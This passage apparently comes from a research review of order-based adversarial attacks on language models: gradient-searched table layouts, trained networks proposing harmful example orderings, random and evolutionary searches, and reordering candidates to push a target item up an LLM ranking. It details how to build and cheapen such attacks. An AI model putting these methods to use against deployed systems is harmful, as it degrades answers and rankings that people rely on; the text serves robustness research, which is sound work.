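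Overlap between the two attacks has the opposite effect. If a question already fails under the worst row order, a bad column order can do little further harm. This would explain the Llama result on WTQ, where each attack alone already does a lot of damage.

### The attendance table

Dong and colleagues print one attacked table in full. It comes from WTQ and lists nine Australian and international sports competitions, with total spectators, average match attendance and year. The question is which competition had the largest average attendance, and the answer is the State of Origin series, with 62,202. With the original table, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finds that number and names the competition.

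ATP swaps the last two columns, so that the year comes before the average attendance. It also moves eight of the nine rows:

| New row | Old row | Competition | Average attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | National Rugby League | 16,643 |
| 2 | 9 | Women's National Basketball League | (blank) |
| 3 | 2 | Australian Football League | 33,484 |
| 4 | 4 | National Basketball League | 4,031 |
| 5 | 3 | Big Bash League | 17,750 |
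| 6 | 8 | State of Origin series | 62,202 |
| 7 | 6 | Super Rugby | 19,348 |
| 8 | 1 | A-League | 12,707 |
| 9 | 7 | Rugby Championship | 44,511 |

With this layout, the model's stated first step is to remove rows with missing values. Instead, it copies out seven of the nine rows, with misspelt names and garbled numbers, and includes the row with the blank cell. It then jumps from step 1 to step 3, starts to state the maximum and stops at "62". The judge scored this answer 0.1, but its ROUGE-L score was a perfect 1.0 because the copied rows contain the words "State of Origin series".

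The blank cell may have triggered the detour. The attack moved it from the last row to the second, where the model reads it early. But the description mentions missing entries in both versions of the prompt, so the model had that cue before the attack too.

The printed answer stops partway through a number, at 62, and the correct maximum also begins with 62. The model may have been about to give the right answer when it reached a limit on output length. The paper doesn't mention such a limit, but if there was one, the ordering did harm partly by making the output longer. ATP's objective could encourage this, because it lowers the probability that the model gives the reference answer immediately after the prompt, whereas this model normally works through the problem first. An ordering that makes the model write more before answering could satisfy the objective even if the model would have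 reached the correct answer.

### Attention inside the model

In the same example, Dong and colleagues measured how much attention the tokens of the generated answer paid to each table cell, summed over the middle layers. After the attack, attention to the cell that names the State of Origin series fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032, and attention to its attendance figure fell from 0.0082 to 0.0025. The cells with the most attention now belonged to other competitions, including the Women's National Basketball League and the Big Bash League. They conclude that the new layout misdirects the model's search for evidence.

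The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two answers are different texts. The original answer gets to the winning row almost immediately. The attacked answer mostly copies the table, and a model has to attend to each row it copies. Lower attention to the correct row could therefore be a result of the rambling answer rather than its cause. A fairer test would put the same answer text after both tables and compare the attention from its tokens.

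A second measurement avoids this problem because it uses only tokens in the table. Writing a table as text puts the last cell of each row next to the first cell of the following row, although the two cells have no special relation. Average attention from the first token of a row to the last token of the previous one rose from 0.017 to 0.026, while attention within rows fell slightly, from 0.0093 to 0.0086. But the attack also changed the last column from years to attendance figures. Any layout with attendance last might produce the same rise, including one that leaves the answer intact. The measurements cover a single table and include no harmless reordering for comparison, so they offer only a plausible mechanism.

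### Low scores before the attack

The open models do badly even on the original tables, and much worse than in the study by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, whose set-up Dong and colleagues follow. That study used a different judge, DeepSeek-V3, which graded answers out of 10, and counted grades of at least 7 as correct. For comparison, the share of correct answers can be converted into a minimum average score. If 89 percent of answers earn at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average must be at least 0.89 × 0.7, or 0.62.

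| Model and dataset | Graded correct in *TableLLM* | Lowest average this allows | Average in the ATP study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, WTQ | 72% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, TATQA | 74% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, FeTaQA | 83% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| TableLLM-8B, WTQ | 89% | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| TableLLM-8B, TATQA | 90% | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| TableLLM-8B, FeTaQA | 93% | 0.65 | 0.29 |

For Llama, the last column uses the instruction-tuned version, which scores higher than the base model. Every average in the ATP study is still below the floor, so the choice of measure cannot explain the gap. A stricter judge could explain part of it, but GPT-4o scores above 90 percent in both studies.

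The more likely causes are the prompts and the output limit. TableLLM-8B was trained on questions from these three datasets, with its own prompt format and written-out reasoning, yet it does worse than the general-purpose Llama in the ATP study. A limit that cuts reasoning short would greatly lower its scores. It would also lower the scores of the two DeepSeek models, which originally score between 0.11 and 0.29.

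This makes the size of the damage hard to generalise. If the models could finish their answers, their accuracy would start higher and have further to fall, but they might also recover from a bad ordering. Weak starting scores do not fully explain the sensitivity, since GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 start near 0.9 and also lose accuracy when their tables are shuffled.

### How large the chance variation could be

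Dong and colleagues report scores without confidence intervals. If they used all of *TableLLM*'s WTQ questions except the 3 percent they removed, they had about 614. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the standard error of the difference between two averages on the same questions is at most $1/\sqrt{614}$, or about 0.04. The joint attack lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score by 0.24, six times that bound, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

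The smaller differences are less certain. On WTQ, the row and column attacks differ by only 0.01 to 0.04 for any one model, which could be noise. The overall advantage for columns is more convincing because it never reverses in 30 comparisons, but these are not independent, since all ten models answer the same questions. Paired confidence intervals, which use the difference on each question, would settle such cases, and Zhang, Fan and colleagues report them for their own accuracy comparisons. The ATP paper's running text also assigns one FeTaQA result to TATQA, so its results tables are safer for individual figures.

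## Networks trained to propose harmful orderings

ATP runs a new search for each table. In tests by Dong and colleagues, a 20-step search took about 10 seconds per table on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip. A five-step search takes about 3 seconds but does less damage. An attacker with thousands of prompts could instead train a small network once, then use it to output a harmful ordering for each prompt in a single pass.

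In *PEARL*, Chen and colleagues train a network called P-Net to propose harmful orderings of worked examples. They use it mainly to train a language model, but they also tested it as an attack on Llama-3-8B.

### From worked examples to an ordering

P-Net works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the worked examples, then the new problem with its correct answer. A marker token comes before each of these items, and the encoder's output at that marker is the item's vector. This gives $h_1,\dots,h_n$ for the examples and $h_{n+1}$ for the problem.
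2. A *bilinear* layer, which multiplies two vectors through a learned matrix, scores every pair of examples.
3. Gumbel–Sinkhorn adds noise to the scores and turns them into a soft ordering.

With the example vectors as the rows of a matrix $H$, the second step is

$$R = g\left(HWH^{\top}\right)$$

where $W$ is the learned matrix and $g$ is a non-linear function. The problem's own vector $h_{n+1}$ drops out here. The correct answer therefore affects the scores only through the encoder's attention, which lets each example's vector draw on the problem and its answer.

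$R_{ij}$ is simplest to read as the score for putting example *j* in the slot where example *i* stood. Chen and colleagues describe it as how much harder the task might become if the two examples traded places. Taken literally, that would make the matrix symmetric, since swapping *i* with *j* is the same as swapping *j* with *i*. A symmetric matrix would give *b, c, a* and *c, a, b* the same total score, because each rearrangement undoes the other. But $W$ need not be symmetric, so the network can score them differently.

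On this reading, the network has to know which example stood where. With two examples, and leaving out $g$, the score for keeping the order minus the score for swapping it is

$$R_{11}+R_{22}-R_{12}-R_{21} = (h_1-h_2)^{\top}W(h_1-h_2)$$

This number stays the same when the two vectors trade places. If the encoder ignored order, the network would either keep both *a, b* and *b, a* or swap both, and one of the two would end up in the less harmful order. The encoder's vectors therefore have to carry some information about position, which is possible because the encoder reads the examples as a sequence. P-Net may still propose different final orderings from different starting orders, so an attacker could feed in several starting orders to collect several proposals.

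### Training the network

P-Net's training maximises the victim's loss on the correct answer, minus the entropy penalty:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(\Pi) - \beta\,h(\Pi)\right]$$

Here $\Pi$ is the sampled soft ordering, $\phi$ denotes the network's weights, and the average is over training prompts and noise. The gradient follows the same path as in ATP, but it adjusts weights shared across all prompts instead of the parameters of a single table.

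The encoder comes from FLAN-large, an existing text model. To train the network and the language model together, Chen and colleagues use 80 Sinkhorn rounds, a temperature of 0.1 and an entropy weight of 1.0. They train only small matrices added to the encoder's frozen weights, with a twentieth as many parameters as the matrices they add to the language model. The training set has 1,950 prompts from 13 tasks, and two passes over it in batches of 16 take 246 steps on a single GPU. They list no separate settings for the attack on a fixed Llama-3-8B and don't say which prompts the network trained on before that attack.

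The attack also uses a noise setting of 0.3. If this value multiplies the Gumbel noise, the noise does little to sharpen the samples. For two tied examples, about 58 percent of draws would give each example a weight between 0.05 and 0.95 in the first slot. To produce sharp samples, the network would have to learn scores that are far apart, which the entropy penalty encourages. The paper does not describe how the attack rounds its samples.

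### How close it comes to the worst ordering

Chen and colleagues tested P-Net on the same prompts as their exhaustive search. These come from two tasks, continuing an information-seeking dialogue and answering "why" questions, and the score is ROUGE-L. Let $\mu$ be a prompt's average score over all *n*! orderings and $\omega$ its score under the attack. The attack succeeds at threshold $\delta$ if

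$$\frac{\mu-\omega}{\mu} \ge \delta$$

Suppose the six orderings of three examples score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, for an average of 0.4. If an attack must cause a 50 percent drop from the average to succeed, finding the ordering that scores 0.1 is a success, because the drop is 75 percent, but finding the one that scores 0.3 is a failure, because the drop is only 25 percent.

Chen and colleagues report that, at a threshold of 50 percent, P-Net's success rates came close to those of exhaustive search across different numbers of examples, though they show P-Net's results only as curves. Exhaustive search had success rates of over 50 percent on one task and over 80 percent on the other. Unlike exhaustive search, P-Net proposes one ordering per prompt without testing any.

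Comparing the network with the true worst case is possible only because the lists are so short. Even with six examples, trying every ordering for 100 prompts takes 72,000 answers from the model. With ten examples, a single prompt would take 3.6 million, so nobody can make the comparison on lists of that length, where an attacker would need the network most.

P-Net's evaluation lacks a random-ordering baseline. With two examples, a random choice finds the worse order half the time. With more examples, random orderings could still do well if many of them are bad. For a prompt with an average score of 0.6, as many as 57 percent of the orderings could score 0.3 or less if all the others scored 1. That is an extreme case, but without the baseline it is hard to tell how much of P-Net's success comes from what it learned.

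Reported success rates also vary. The abstract of *PEARL* gives a rate of nearly 80 percent, while Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) reported nearly 100 percent in *Simple Permutations Can Fool Llama*, an earlier workshop version with the same kind of network. The threshold may explain some of the difference. At a threshold of zero, exhaustive search succeeds on every prompt, because the worst score can never exceed the average. Even at 50 percent, a successful attack can depend on an ordering that an ordinary user would rarely encounter. If 719 of the 720 possible orderings of six examples give a perfect answer and one gives a useless answer, the prompt counts as a successful attack.

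### Doing without the correct answer

P-Net's access to the correct answer during the attack probably helps it a lot. For example, it could learn to put the examples that most resemble the correct answer in positions that tend to have little influence on the victim's output. An attacker who doesn't know the answer could instead give P-Net the victim's own answer to the original prompt. Dong and colleagues' label-free search, which also starts from the model's own output, kept most of its effectiveness on tables, so the substitution might work for P-Net too, but Chen and colleagues did not try it.

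A network trained to find helpful orderings suggests that a trained network could propose harmful ones without being given the correct answer. Jiao, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Embracing Positional Bias in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Permutation Equivariant Neural Networks*, trained a network called EMBER to put the options of a multiple-choice question in the order that most helps a language model. EMBER needs the correct answer only during training. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it raised the accuracy of all six models tested by about 3 to 8 percentage points. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 33.1 to 39.5 percent. EMBER has only 2.36 million parameters.

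Jiao and colleagues found that the network moves correct options towards the letters where the model does best. This means it must be able to predict, at least roughly, which option is correct. They trained it on 70 percent of the questions in each subject area of the same benchmark. Reversing the sign of its loss would presumably produce a network that proposes harmful orders without being given the answer, though they did not test this. Its advantage might shrink on unfamiliar questions.

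EMBER also avoids P-Net's dependence on the starting order. It leaves out position information and scores the finished arrangements, so it puts the options in the same final order regardless of their starting order. But it scores all *n*! arrangements, which means 24 for four options and 40,320 for eight, so the design suits only short lists.

### The same idea for event sequences

Chakraborty, Gupta and colleagues (2025) applied a proposal network outside language models in *Differentiable Adversarial Attacks for Marked Temporal Point Processes*. The models they attacked take a history of timed events, such as a shopper's actions on a website, and predict when the next event will happen and what type it will be. The order of events has meaning, so reordering them makes the history false, and the attack, PermTPP, has to keep its changes small enough to escape notice.

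PermTPP has two parts. The first takes the vector that a prediction model computes for each event, scores every pair of events with a small network, and applies Gumbel–Sinkhorn. The second uses attention to shift the event times so that they increase in the new order. For example, if events at times 1 and 2 swap places, the event from time 2 might move to 1.3 and the event from time 1 to 1.8. One penalty grows with the distance from the original history, and another applies whenever two times are still in the wrong order.

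The case for sharing one network is stronger for event histories than for prompts. A separate score matrix for a history of 500 events, the average length in the health dataset, would need 250,000 free parameters, and that dataset has 10,000 histories. Chakraborty and colleagues train one network on many histories so that it can also handle new ones.

They compared PermTPP with four attacks adapted from work on images and time series. The table gives the victim's accuracy, in percent, at predicting the type of each event:

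| Dataset | No attack | Strongest other attack | PermTPP, full access | PermTPP, substitute model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taobao (shopping) | 43.7 | 18.4 | 9.2 | 16.0 |
| Twitter | 60.5 | 58.9 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Electricity | 93.0 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 91.9 |
| Health | 63.7 | 62.9 | 42.6 | 61.7 |

The third column also assumes full access to the victim model. PermTPP reduced accuracy the most on all four datasets. Across both accuracy and errors in predicted times, with and without full access, it came first in 13 of the 16 comparisons in the results table, although the paper's text gives the number as 14.

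At least two of the other attacks follow the gradient on each history separately, so a trained network can beat a new search on each history. But those attacks only shift event times, and their gradients don't account for the effect of changing the order. A per-history search over orderings might have done much better. Chakraborty and colleagues also don't separate the harm caused by reordering from that caused by shifting the times, so PermTPP's results are only weak evidence about orderings.

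### One network or a fresh search for each prompt

No published test compares P-Net and ATP on the same prompts. P-Net is designed to handle a single list. For a table, it would need one set of vectors for the rows and another for the columns.

The costs are easier to compare. If P-Net gets one update per training step, its 246 steps of 16 prompts take 3,936 forward and backward runs of the victim model. A search like ATP takes 20 such runs for every prompt:

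| Prompts attacked | Runs with a search on each prompt | Runs with a trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3,936 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 3,936 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 3,936 |

Training therefore takes less computation than search after about 200 prompts. This figure is rough because *PEARL*'s algorithm allows several network updates per step, and an attack on a fixed model may need more or less training. After training, each new prompt needs one pass through an encoder with a few hundred million parameters, which takes roughly a thousandth of the arithmetic of 20 search steps on a victim with 8 billion parameters. Chakraborty and colleagues also claim faster attacks for PermTPP but give no timings.

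The network needs training data, including correct answers, from prompts like the ones it will attack, while a search needs only the prompt it is attacking. The search also measures the victim's loss on that prompt at every step, whereas the network outputs an ordering without checking whether it does any harm, so a network trained on short dialogues could fail on financial questions unnoticed. The network may also need retraining whenever the victim changes.

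An attacker with gradients could combine the two methods by starting the search from the network's scores instead of from an even blend. This might help ATP in particular, since its entropy penalty can fix much of the ordering within the first few steps. An attacker without gradients could draw twenty orderings from the network with different noise, send each to the victim and keep the most harmful. This would take the same number of queries as testing twenty random shuffles.

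P-Net can work without gradients at attack time because it has its own encoder and reads plain text. PermTPP still needs event vectors from inside a prediction model, so an attacker without access to the victim has to take them from a substitute. Both networks need gradients during training, so an attack on a hosted commercial model would need a substitute for training too. In the PermTPP experiments, the substitute was mostly the same type of model as the victim, trained on the same data from a different random start. Even so, the drop in accuracy shrank from 21 points to 2 on the health data, but only from 34 to 28 on the shopping data.

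## Gradient search compared with search without gradients

An attacker can also search for harmful orderings without gradients, by trying them out. Dong and colleagues compared ATP with five such methods: one random shuffle of both rows and columns, the worst of 20 such shuffles, reversing the rows, reversing the columns, and an evolutionary search. The evolutionary search starts from the original order and a few random ones, then varies the most harmful ones. It tests five orderings at the start and five more in each of five generations, for a total of 30 queries per table.

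| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WTQ | Ten models, WTQ | Ten models, TATQA | Ten models, FeTaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Rows reversed | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Columns reversed | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| One random shuffle | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Worst of 20 shuffles | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Evolutionary search | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
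| Gradient search (ATP) | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

ATP produced the lowest score for every model on every dataset, but a single shuffle, with no search, causes much of the same drop. One shuffle lowers Llama's score on WTQ by 0.15, compared with 0.24 for ATP. Averaged over the ten models, a single shuffle causes 47 to 65 percent of the drop that ATP causes, depending on the dataset, and ATP lowers scores by only 0.03 to 0.04 more than the evolutionary search does.

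### Why one shuffle does so much damage

Shuffling the tables harms performance on average, so the original order must be unusually easy for the models to read. One possible reason is that people sort tables by date or rank, put related rows together and put names in the first column. Another is that the tables in WTQ and FeTaQA come from Wikipedia, so a model may have seen many of them during training.

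The reversals are only weak evidence for grouping. Reversing the rows leaves each row next to the same neighbours and lowers Llama's score on WTQ by only 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the random shuffle, but the shuffle moves both rows and columns while each reversal moves only one of them. The drops from the two reversals add up to 0.13, close to the shuffle's drop. Averaged over the ten models, the sum is within 0.01 of the shuffle's drop on all three datasets. A fairer test would compare reversed rows with shuffled rows and leave the columns in place.

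Memorization of particular tables is probably not the main reason shuffling lowers scores. Shuffling reduces the average score by a larger percentage on TATQA, whose tables come from financial reports, than on either Wikipedia dataset. TableLLM-8B, which was trained on questions from all three datasets, loses no larger a share of its score than Llama. Models may still have learned the usual conventions for tables, and shuffling breaks those conventions whether or not the table was in the training data.

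The shuffled table is a better baseline than the original for judging how much the gradient helps. Relative to that baseline, ATP lowers Llama's score on WTQ by 0.09, while the evolutionary search lowers it by 0.03.

### What each search costs

ATP also used more computation than the other searches. Each of its 20 steps needs a forward and a backward pass. In ordinary training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. By that count, the 20 steps take about as much computation as 60 forward passes, while the searches without gradients use 20 or 30.

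This probably overstates the compute ATP needs. In each layer, an ordinary backward pass computes gradients for the layer's inputs and for its weights, which take about equal amounts of compute. ATP never changes the victim's weights, so it can skip the weight gradients. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass when the original weights stay frozen. Twenty steps would then take about as much compute as 40 forward passes.

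Dong and colleagues also ran a shorter search, which is the best evidence on the budget question. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WTQ:

| Search | Cost in forward passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One shuffle | 1 | 0.31 |
| Worst of 20 shuffles | 20 | 0.29 |
| Evolutionary search | 30 | 0.28 |
| Gradient search, 5 steps | 10–15 | 0.26 |
| Gradient search, 20 steps | 40–60 | 0.22 |

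Five gradient steps harm the model more than 30 evolutionary queries while using at most half the compute, so ATP's advantage here doesn't come just from a larger compute budget. But the difference is only 0.02, which could be chance on a test set of this size.

Forward passes are also an imperfect unit. ATP pads the cells to equal length, so each of its passes may process a longer input. But a search that scores orderings by the model's answers has to generate a full answer for each one, which is slow because the model generates one token at a time. ATP takes 10 seconds for 20 steps and 3 seconds for five, or roughly half a second per step. Dong and colleagues give no times for the other searches, so it is unclear which method is faster.

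### How far random sampling gets

Suppose a fraction $q$ of all orderings is bad enough for the attacker's purpose. The chance that $R$ random orderings include at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^R$$

| Share of orderings that are bad enough | 20 tries | 50 tries | 300 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 26% |

Random sampling works as well on a table with a billion layouts as on a list of ten examples if bad orderings are equally common in both, because the formula does not include the number of items. A gradient helps most when the worst orderings are rare and much worse than the merely bad ones.

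In research on worked examples, a modest sample of orderings is often enough to find a good one. Li and colleagues drew 128 random orderings for each task, chose the one with the highest accuracy on a development set, and tested it on new questions. On classification tasks, sampling 16 to 32 orderings recovered over 98 percent of the accuracy of the best of those 128. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orderings, so the 128 could miss a much better one, and a similar search for harmful orderings could miss a much worse one.

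In the table results, a single shuffle lowers Llama's score on WTQ by about a third, to 0.31. The reported worst-of-20 score is barely lower, at 0.29, which is puzzling. If each shuffle spoiled a random third of the answers, 20 shuffles would spoil more than 99.9 percent of them at least once, and the worst-of-20 score would be close to zero.

One explanation is that the model fails the same questions under almost every shuffle and rarely fails the others, so trying more shuffles adds little. Another possibility is that Dong and colleagues chose the worst of the 20 shuffles by the model's loss, as ATP does, rather than by the judged answer. They call it the strongest attack of the 20 but don't give the criterion. If they used the loss, choosing by the judged answer would give a lower score, and ATP's lead over random sampling might shrink or disappear.

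### Telling order effects from noise

Taking the worst of many tries can make a model look order-sensitive when it is not. Suppose order has no effect, but the model samples its answers at random and gets a given question right 95 percent of the time. The chance that it is right on all 20 tries is only 36 percent, so a worst-of-20 test would report an accuracy of 36 percent instead of 95. Mambwe (2026), in *Permutation-based Reasoning and Intelligence Search Method (PRISM)*, warns of the same bias in searches for the best ordering, where repeated noisy queries make the best score look better than it is.

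The simplest control, similar to one in Paruchuri and colleagues' audit, is to send one ordering 20 times and take the worst answer. If 20 different orderings produce a larger drop, the extra drop is due to order. A tester can also run the search's selected ordering several more times. If it only looked bad by chance, its accuracy will return to about 95 percent.

This bias affects ATP less than the other searches. ATP follows the loss, which varies only by small numerical errors for a given input, and the model then answers the final table once. If the other searches picked their worst ordering by the model's answer, noise would have lowered their scores and made them look stronger. ATP still scored lower, so this kind of noise can't explain why ATP did more harm.

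### When a smarter search helps

An evolutionary search assumes that small changes to a harmful ordering usually give another harmful one. Mambwe proposes checking this first by measuring the correlation between the scores of orderings that are one move apart. If the correlation is near zero, changing a harmful ordering is no better than drawing a new one.

Mambwe tested this idea by searching for the best orderings in problems small enough to score every ordering. One problem was to order the seven parts of a neural network, where 14 of the 5,040 possible orders are optimal. The correlation between the scores of neighbouring orders was at most 0.06. An evolutionary search found an optimal order in 19 of 40 runs, while random sampling with the same budget did so in 30 of 40.

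Another was a set of six reasoning instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Here the correlation was 0.55 when a single instruction moved to a new place, so evolution had something to work with. But it needed 9.9 tries on average to find an optimal order, against 10.8 for random sampling. Sixty of the 720 orders tied for the best score, so a random search was likely to find one quickly. (The order of these instructions does carry meaning, because the model does badly when told to answer before it computes.)

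These results may explain why evolution barely beat the worst of 20 shuffles on tables. Five generations of five orderings give the search few chances to improve, and a table's loss may change abruptly when two rows swap. Dong and colleagues don't report the correlation between the losses of neighbouring layouts, though it would take little compute to measure.

A search without gradients can also learn from its past tries. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, give each worked example a score and draw orderings by adding Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting. They then test the orderings, keep the best fifth, adjust the scores to make similar orderings more likely, and repeat. The method needs only the model's accuracy on each ordering. They compared it with random sampling of the same number of orderings on five classification tasks. The table gives average accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,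 using the version that fits one set of scores by maximum likelihood:

| Worked examples | Best random ordering | Learned search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 1.8 |

The gain is small with four examples, which have only 24 orderings, and larger with longer lists. Keeping the worst fifth instead of the best would turn the method into an attack, though Batorski and Swoboda did not test this. They choose one ordering for a whole task, so they can average its score over many questions. An attack on a single table would get a much noisier signal from each try, unless the attacker could see the probability of the correct answer.

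Dong and colleagues suggest a different extension for models without gradients, *zeroth-order optimisation*, which estimates the gradient from the loss alone. With $\theta$ for all the parameters, $u$ for a random direction and $\varepsilon$ for a small step, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{L(\theta+\varepsilon u)-L(\theta-\varepsilon u)}{2\varepsilon}\,u$$

A table with ten data rows and five columns has 125 parameters in ATP's two matrices. Measuring the slope for each parameter separately takes 250 queries, whereas a single backward pass computes all the slopes. Measuring along random directions takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate. If a service accepts only text, the search can test only hard orderings, and a small change in $\theta$ usually rounds to the same ordering, so the estimated slope is zero. The search would have to take large steps or average over randomly drawn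 orderings, much as *PLR* does. No attack published in 2026 seems to use zeroth-order search on orderings.

### Results on closed models

For GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5, Dong and colleagues could use only the methods without gradients:

| Dataset | Model | Original | One shuffle | Worst of 20 | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTQ | Gemini-2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| WTQ | GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
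| TATQA | Gemini-2.5 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| TATQA | GPT-4o | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| FeTaQA | Gemini-2.5 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| FeTaQA | GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

On WTQ, the two stronger models each lose about a third of their score to the evolutionary search, compared with 39 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They still lose more points than Llama because they start much higher. Newer models have since replaced both stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems.

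The closed models' results are also consistent with failures clustering on certain questions. One shuffle lowers GPT-4o's score on WTQ by about 18 percent. If each shuffle caused failures on a random set of questions, about 98 percent of the answers would fail at least once in 20 shuffles, but the worst-of-20 score is still 0.65.

### Promoting one candidate in a ranking

The largest attack study on ranking, *Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026), also used plain random search. Its hypothetical attacker is a customer of a ranking service who supplies the list of candidates, sees the resulting ranking, and wants one item near the top. The attacker tries up to 50 random orderings of 25 candidates and keeps the one that ranks the target item highest. This goal is different from making the model's answer as bad as possible.

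They fine-tuned eight open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to rank films, books and fashion products, and ran the attack on 300 lists per model and domain. The targets were items the user had no recorded interaction with in the test data. An attack counted as a success if the target's average rank over the 50 orderings was outside the top five but at least one ordering put it in the top five.

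| Domain | Targets newly promoted into the top five |
|---|---|
| Films | 10–15% |
| Fashion | 23–39% |
| Books | 43–57% |

Larger models were not consistently safer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that position has more influence when the content gives the model less information, as in the book and fashion data. For their main model, Llama-3.2-3B, the success rate on films rose from 2.3 percent with one ordering to 9.0 percent with ten and 12.0 percent with 50.

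The team controlled for the possibility that noise produced this rising curve by running the same search on a reranker designed to ignore the order of its candidates. The success rate stayed at zero on films and books and reached 0.3 percent on fashion, so trying 50 times produces almost no successes on its own.

Random search also wastes queries here because the position effect follows a pattern. On the film data, Llama-3.2-3B ranked these targets higher when they appeared early in the list, but not right at the start. Moving the target to a favourable position improved its rank by 1.9 places on average, more than half of the 3.3 places gained by the best of 50 random orderings. An attacker who had learned the pattern from earlier queries could get much of the benefit with a single ordering.

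Zhang and colleagues also found a way to estimate the risk without choosing a target. They shuffled the candidates at random and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the resulting rankings agreed. Across the 24 combinations of model and domain, agreement correlated at −0.97 with the attack's success rate, so less stable models were much easier to exploit. Differences between domains explain part of this correlation, which was −0.78 after adjusting for them. Among the eight models on films alone, it was −0.54, which is not statistically significant.

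Some of the correlation is also built in, because both numbers come from shuffling the candidates. The more an item's rank varies, the further the best of 50 ranks will usually be above its average. Stability is therefore a useful warning sign, especially for comparing domains, but it doesn't predict what a more powerful search would find.

Zhang and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound for this reason. A gradient search could show how much higher the true figure is. Their rerankers score each candidate by the average log-probability of its tokens, so the target's score has a gradient. One matrix with 625 entries would cover all 25 candidates. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

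## Does an ordering found on one model harm another?

A closed service returns no gradients, so an attacker has to run gradient search on a downloaded model and hope that the ordering it finds also harms the closed model. *Transfer* is the harm that an ordering found on one model does to another, with no further search. If orderings transfer well, anyone with an open model can attack closed services with a single ordinary-looking prompt. Otherwise, gradient search mainly threatens companies that run open models unchanged.

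Three claims sound alike here but have very different support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Many model families are sensitive to order | strong, from audits of dozens of models |
| The attack works on many families when it runs on each model separately | strong for small open models |
| An ordering found on one model harms models from other families | no direct test on language models |

A family is a group of models that share a design and much of their training, such as the four sizes of Qwen2.5. Only the claim in the last row is about transfer, because every family could be order-sensitive, and the attack could succeed on all of them, even if each model had its own worst orderings.

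### What the table attack tested

In their introduction, Dong and colleagues call their harmful layouts "transferable across model families and prompting styles", but their experiments don't test this. They ran ATP separately on each of the ten open models and tested each model only on the layouts found on it. They also didn't compare prompting styles. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 were the obvious targets for transferred layouts, but the team didn't test any on them, and they leave the use of an open model to generate orderings for closed ones to future work. There seems to be no later version of the paper or released code with such a test. The claim in the introduction probably means that the attack works on many model families when it is run on each of them.

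One fixed rearrangement, reversing the columns, harmed every model tested. It depends only on the table, so all twelve models, open and closed, received the same reversed tables. It lowered the average score in all 36 combinations of model and dataset, by between 0.01 and 0.20. But no search on any model produced this ordering, and on average it harmed the open models slightly less than a random shuffle of rows and columns did. All twelve models seem to do better with the original order, but this doesn't show that the same ordering is worst for all of them.

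A layout found on Llama would very probably lower Qwen's score relative to the original table, because most rearrangements do. It therefore shows transfer only if it harms Qwen more than a random shuffle would.

The closest thing to a direct test is Chakraborty and colleagues' attack on models of event sequences, which are not language models. When they computed the attack on a substitute model instead of the victim, it kept most of its effect on shopping data but lost nearly all of it on health data, even though the substitute was mostly the same type of model as the victim. The attack also shifted the times of events, so the results don't isolate the effect of order.

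### How two models rank the same orderings

The best-known evidence against transfer comes from Lu, Bartolo and colleagues' *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021). They used four short reviews, labelled positive or negative, as worked examples in all 24 possible orders, and measured the accuracy of several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3 with each order. For each pair of models, they then computed the rank correlation between the two models' accuracies, which is 1 if both models rank the orders identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

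The correlation between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was 0.05. One order gave 88.7 percent accuracy on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6 percent on the next size down, where guessing would give about 50. Two positive and two negative examples can form six label patterns, such as both positives first, and the models' rankings of these patterns looked just as unrelated.

This is limited evidence that two models from one family can disagree about order, because the comparison uses a single set of four examples. With only 24 orders, two models that rank them independently would still show correlations of about ±0.2 by chance, so a value of 0.05 can't rule out a modest link on other examples.

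The larger GPT-3's accuracy also varied little between orders. In Lu and colleagues' main experiments on the same task, it averaged 93.9 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the smaller GPT-3's averaged 78.0 percent with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. With such small differences, much of the larger model's ranking of orders may be noise, which would pull the correlation towards zero.

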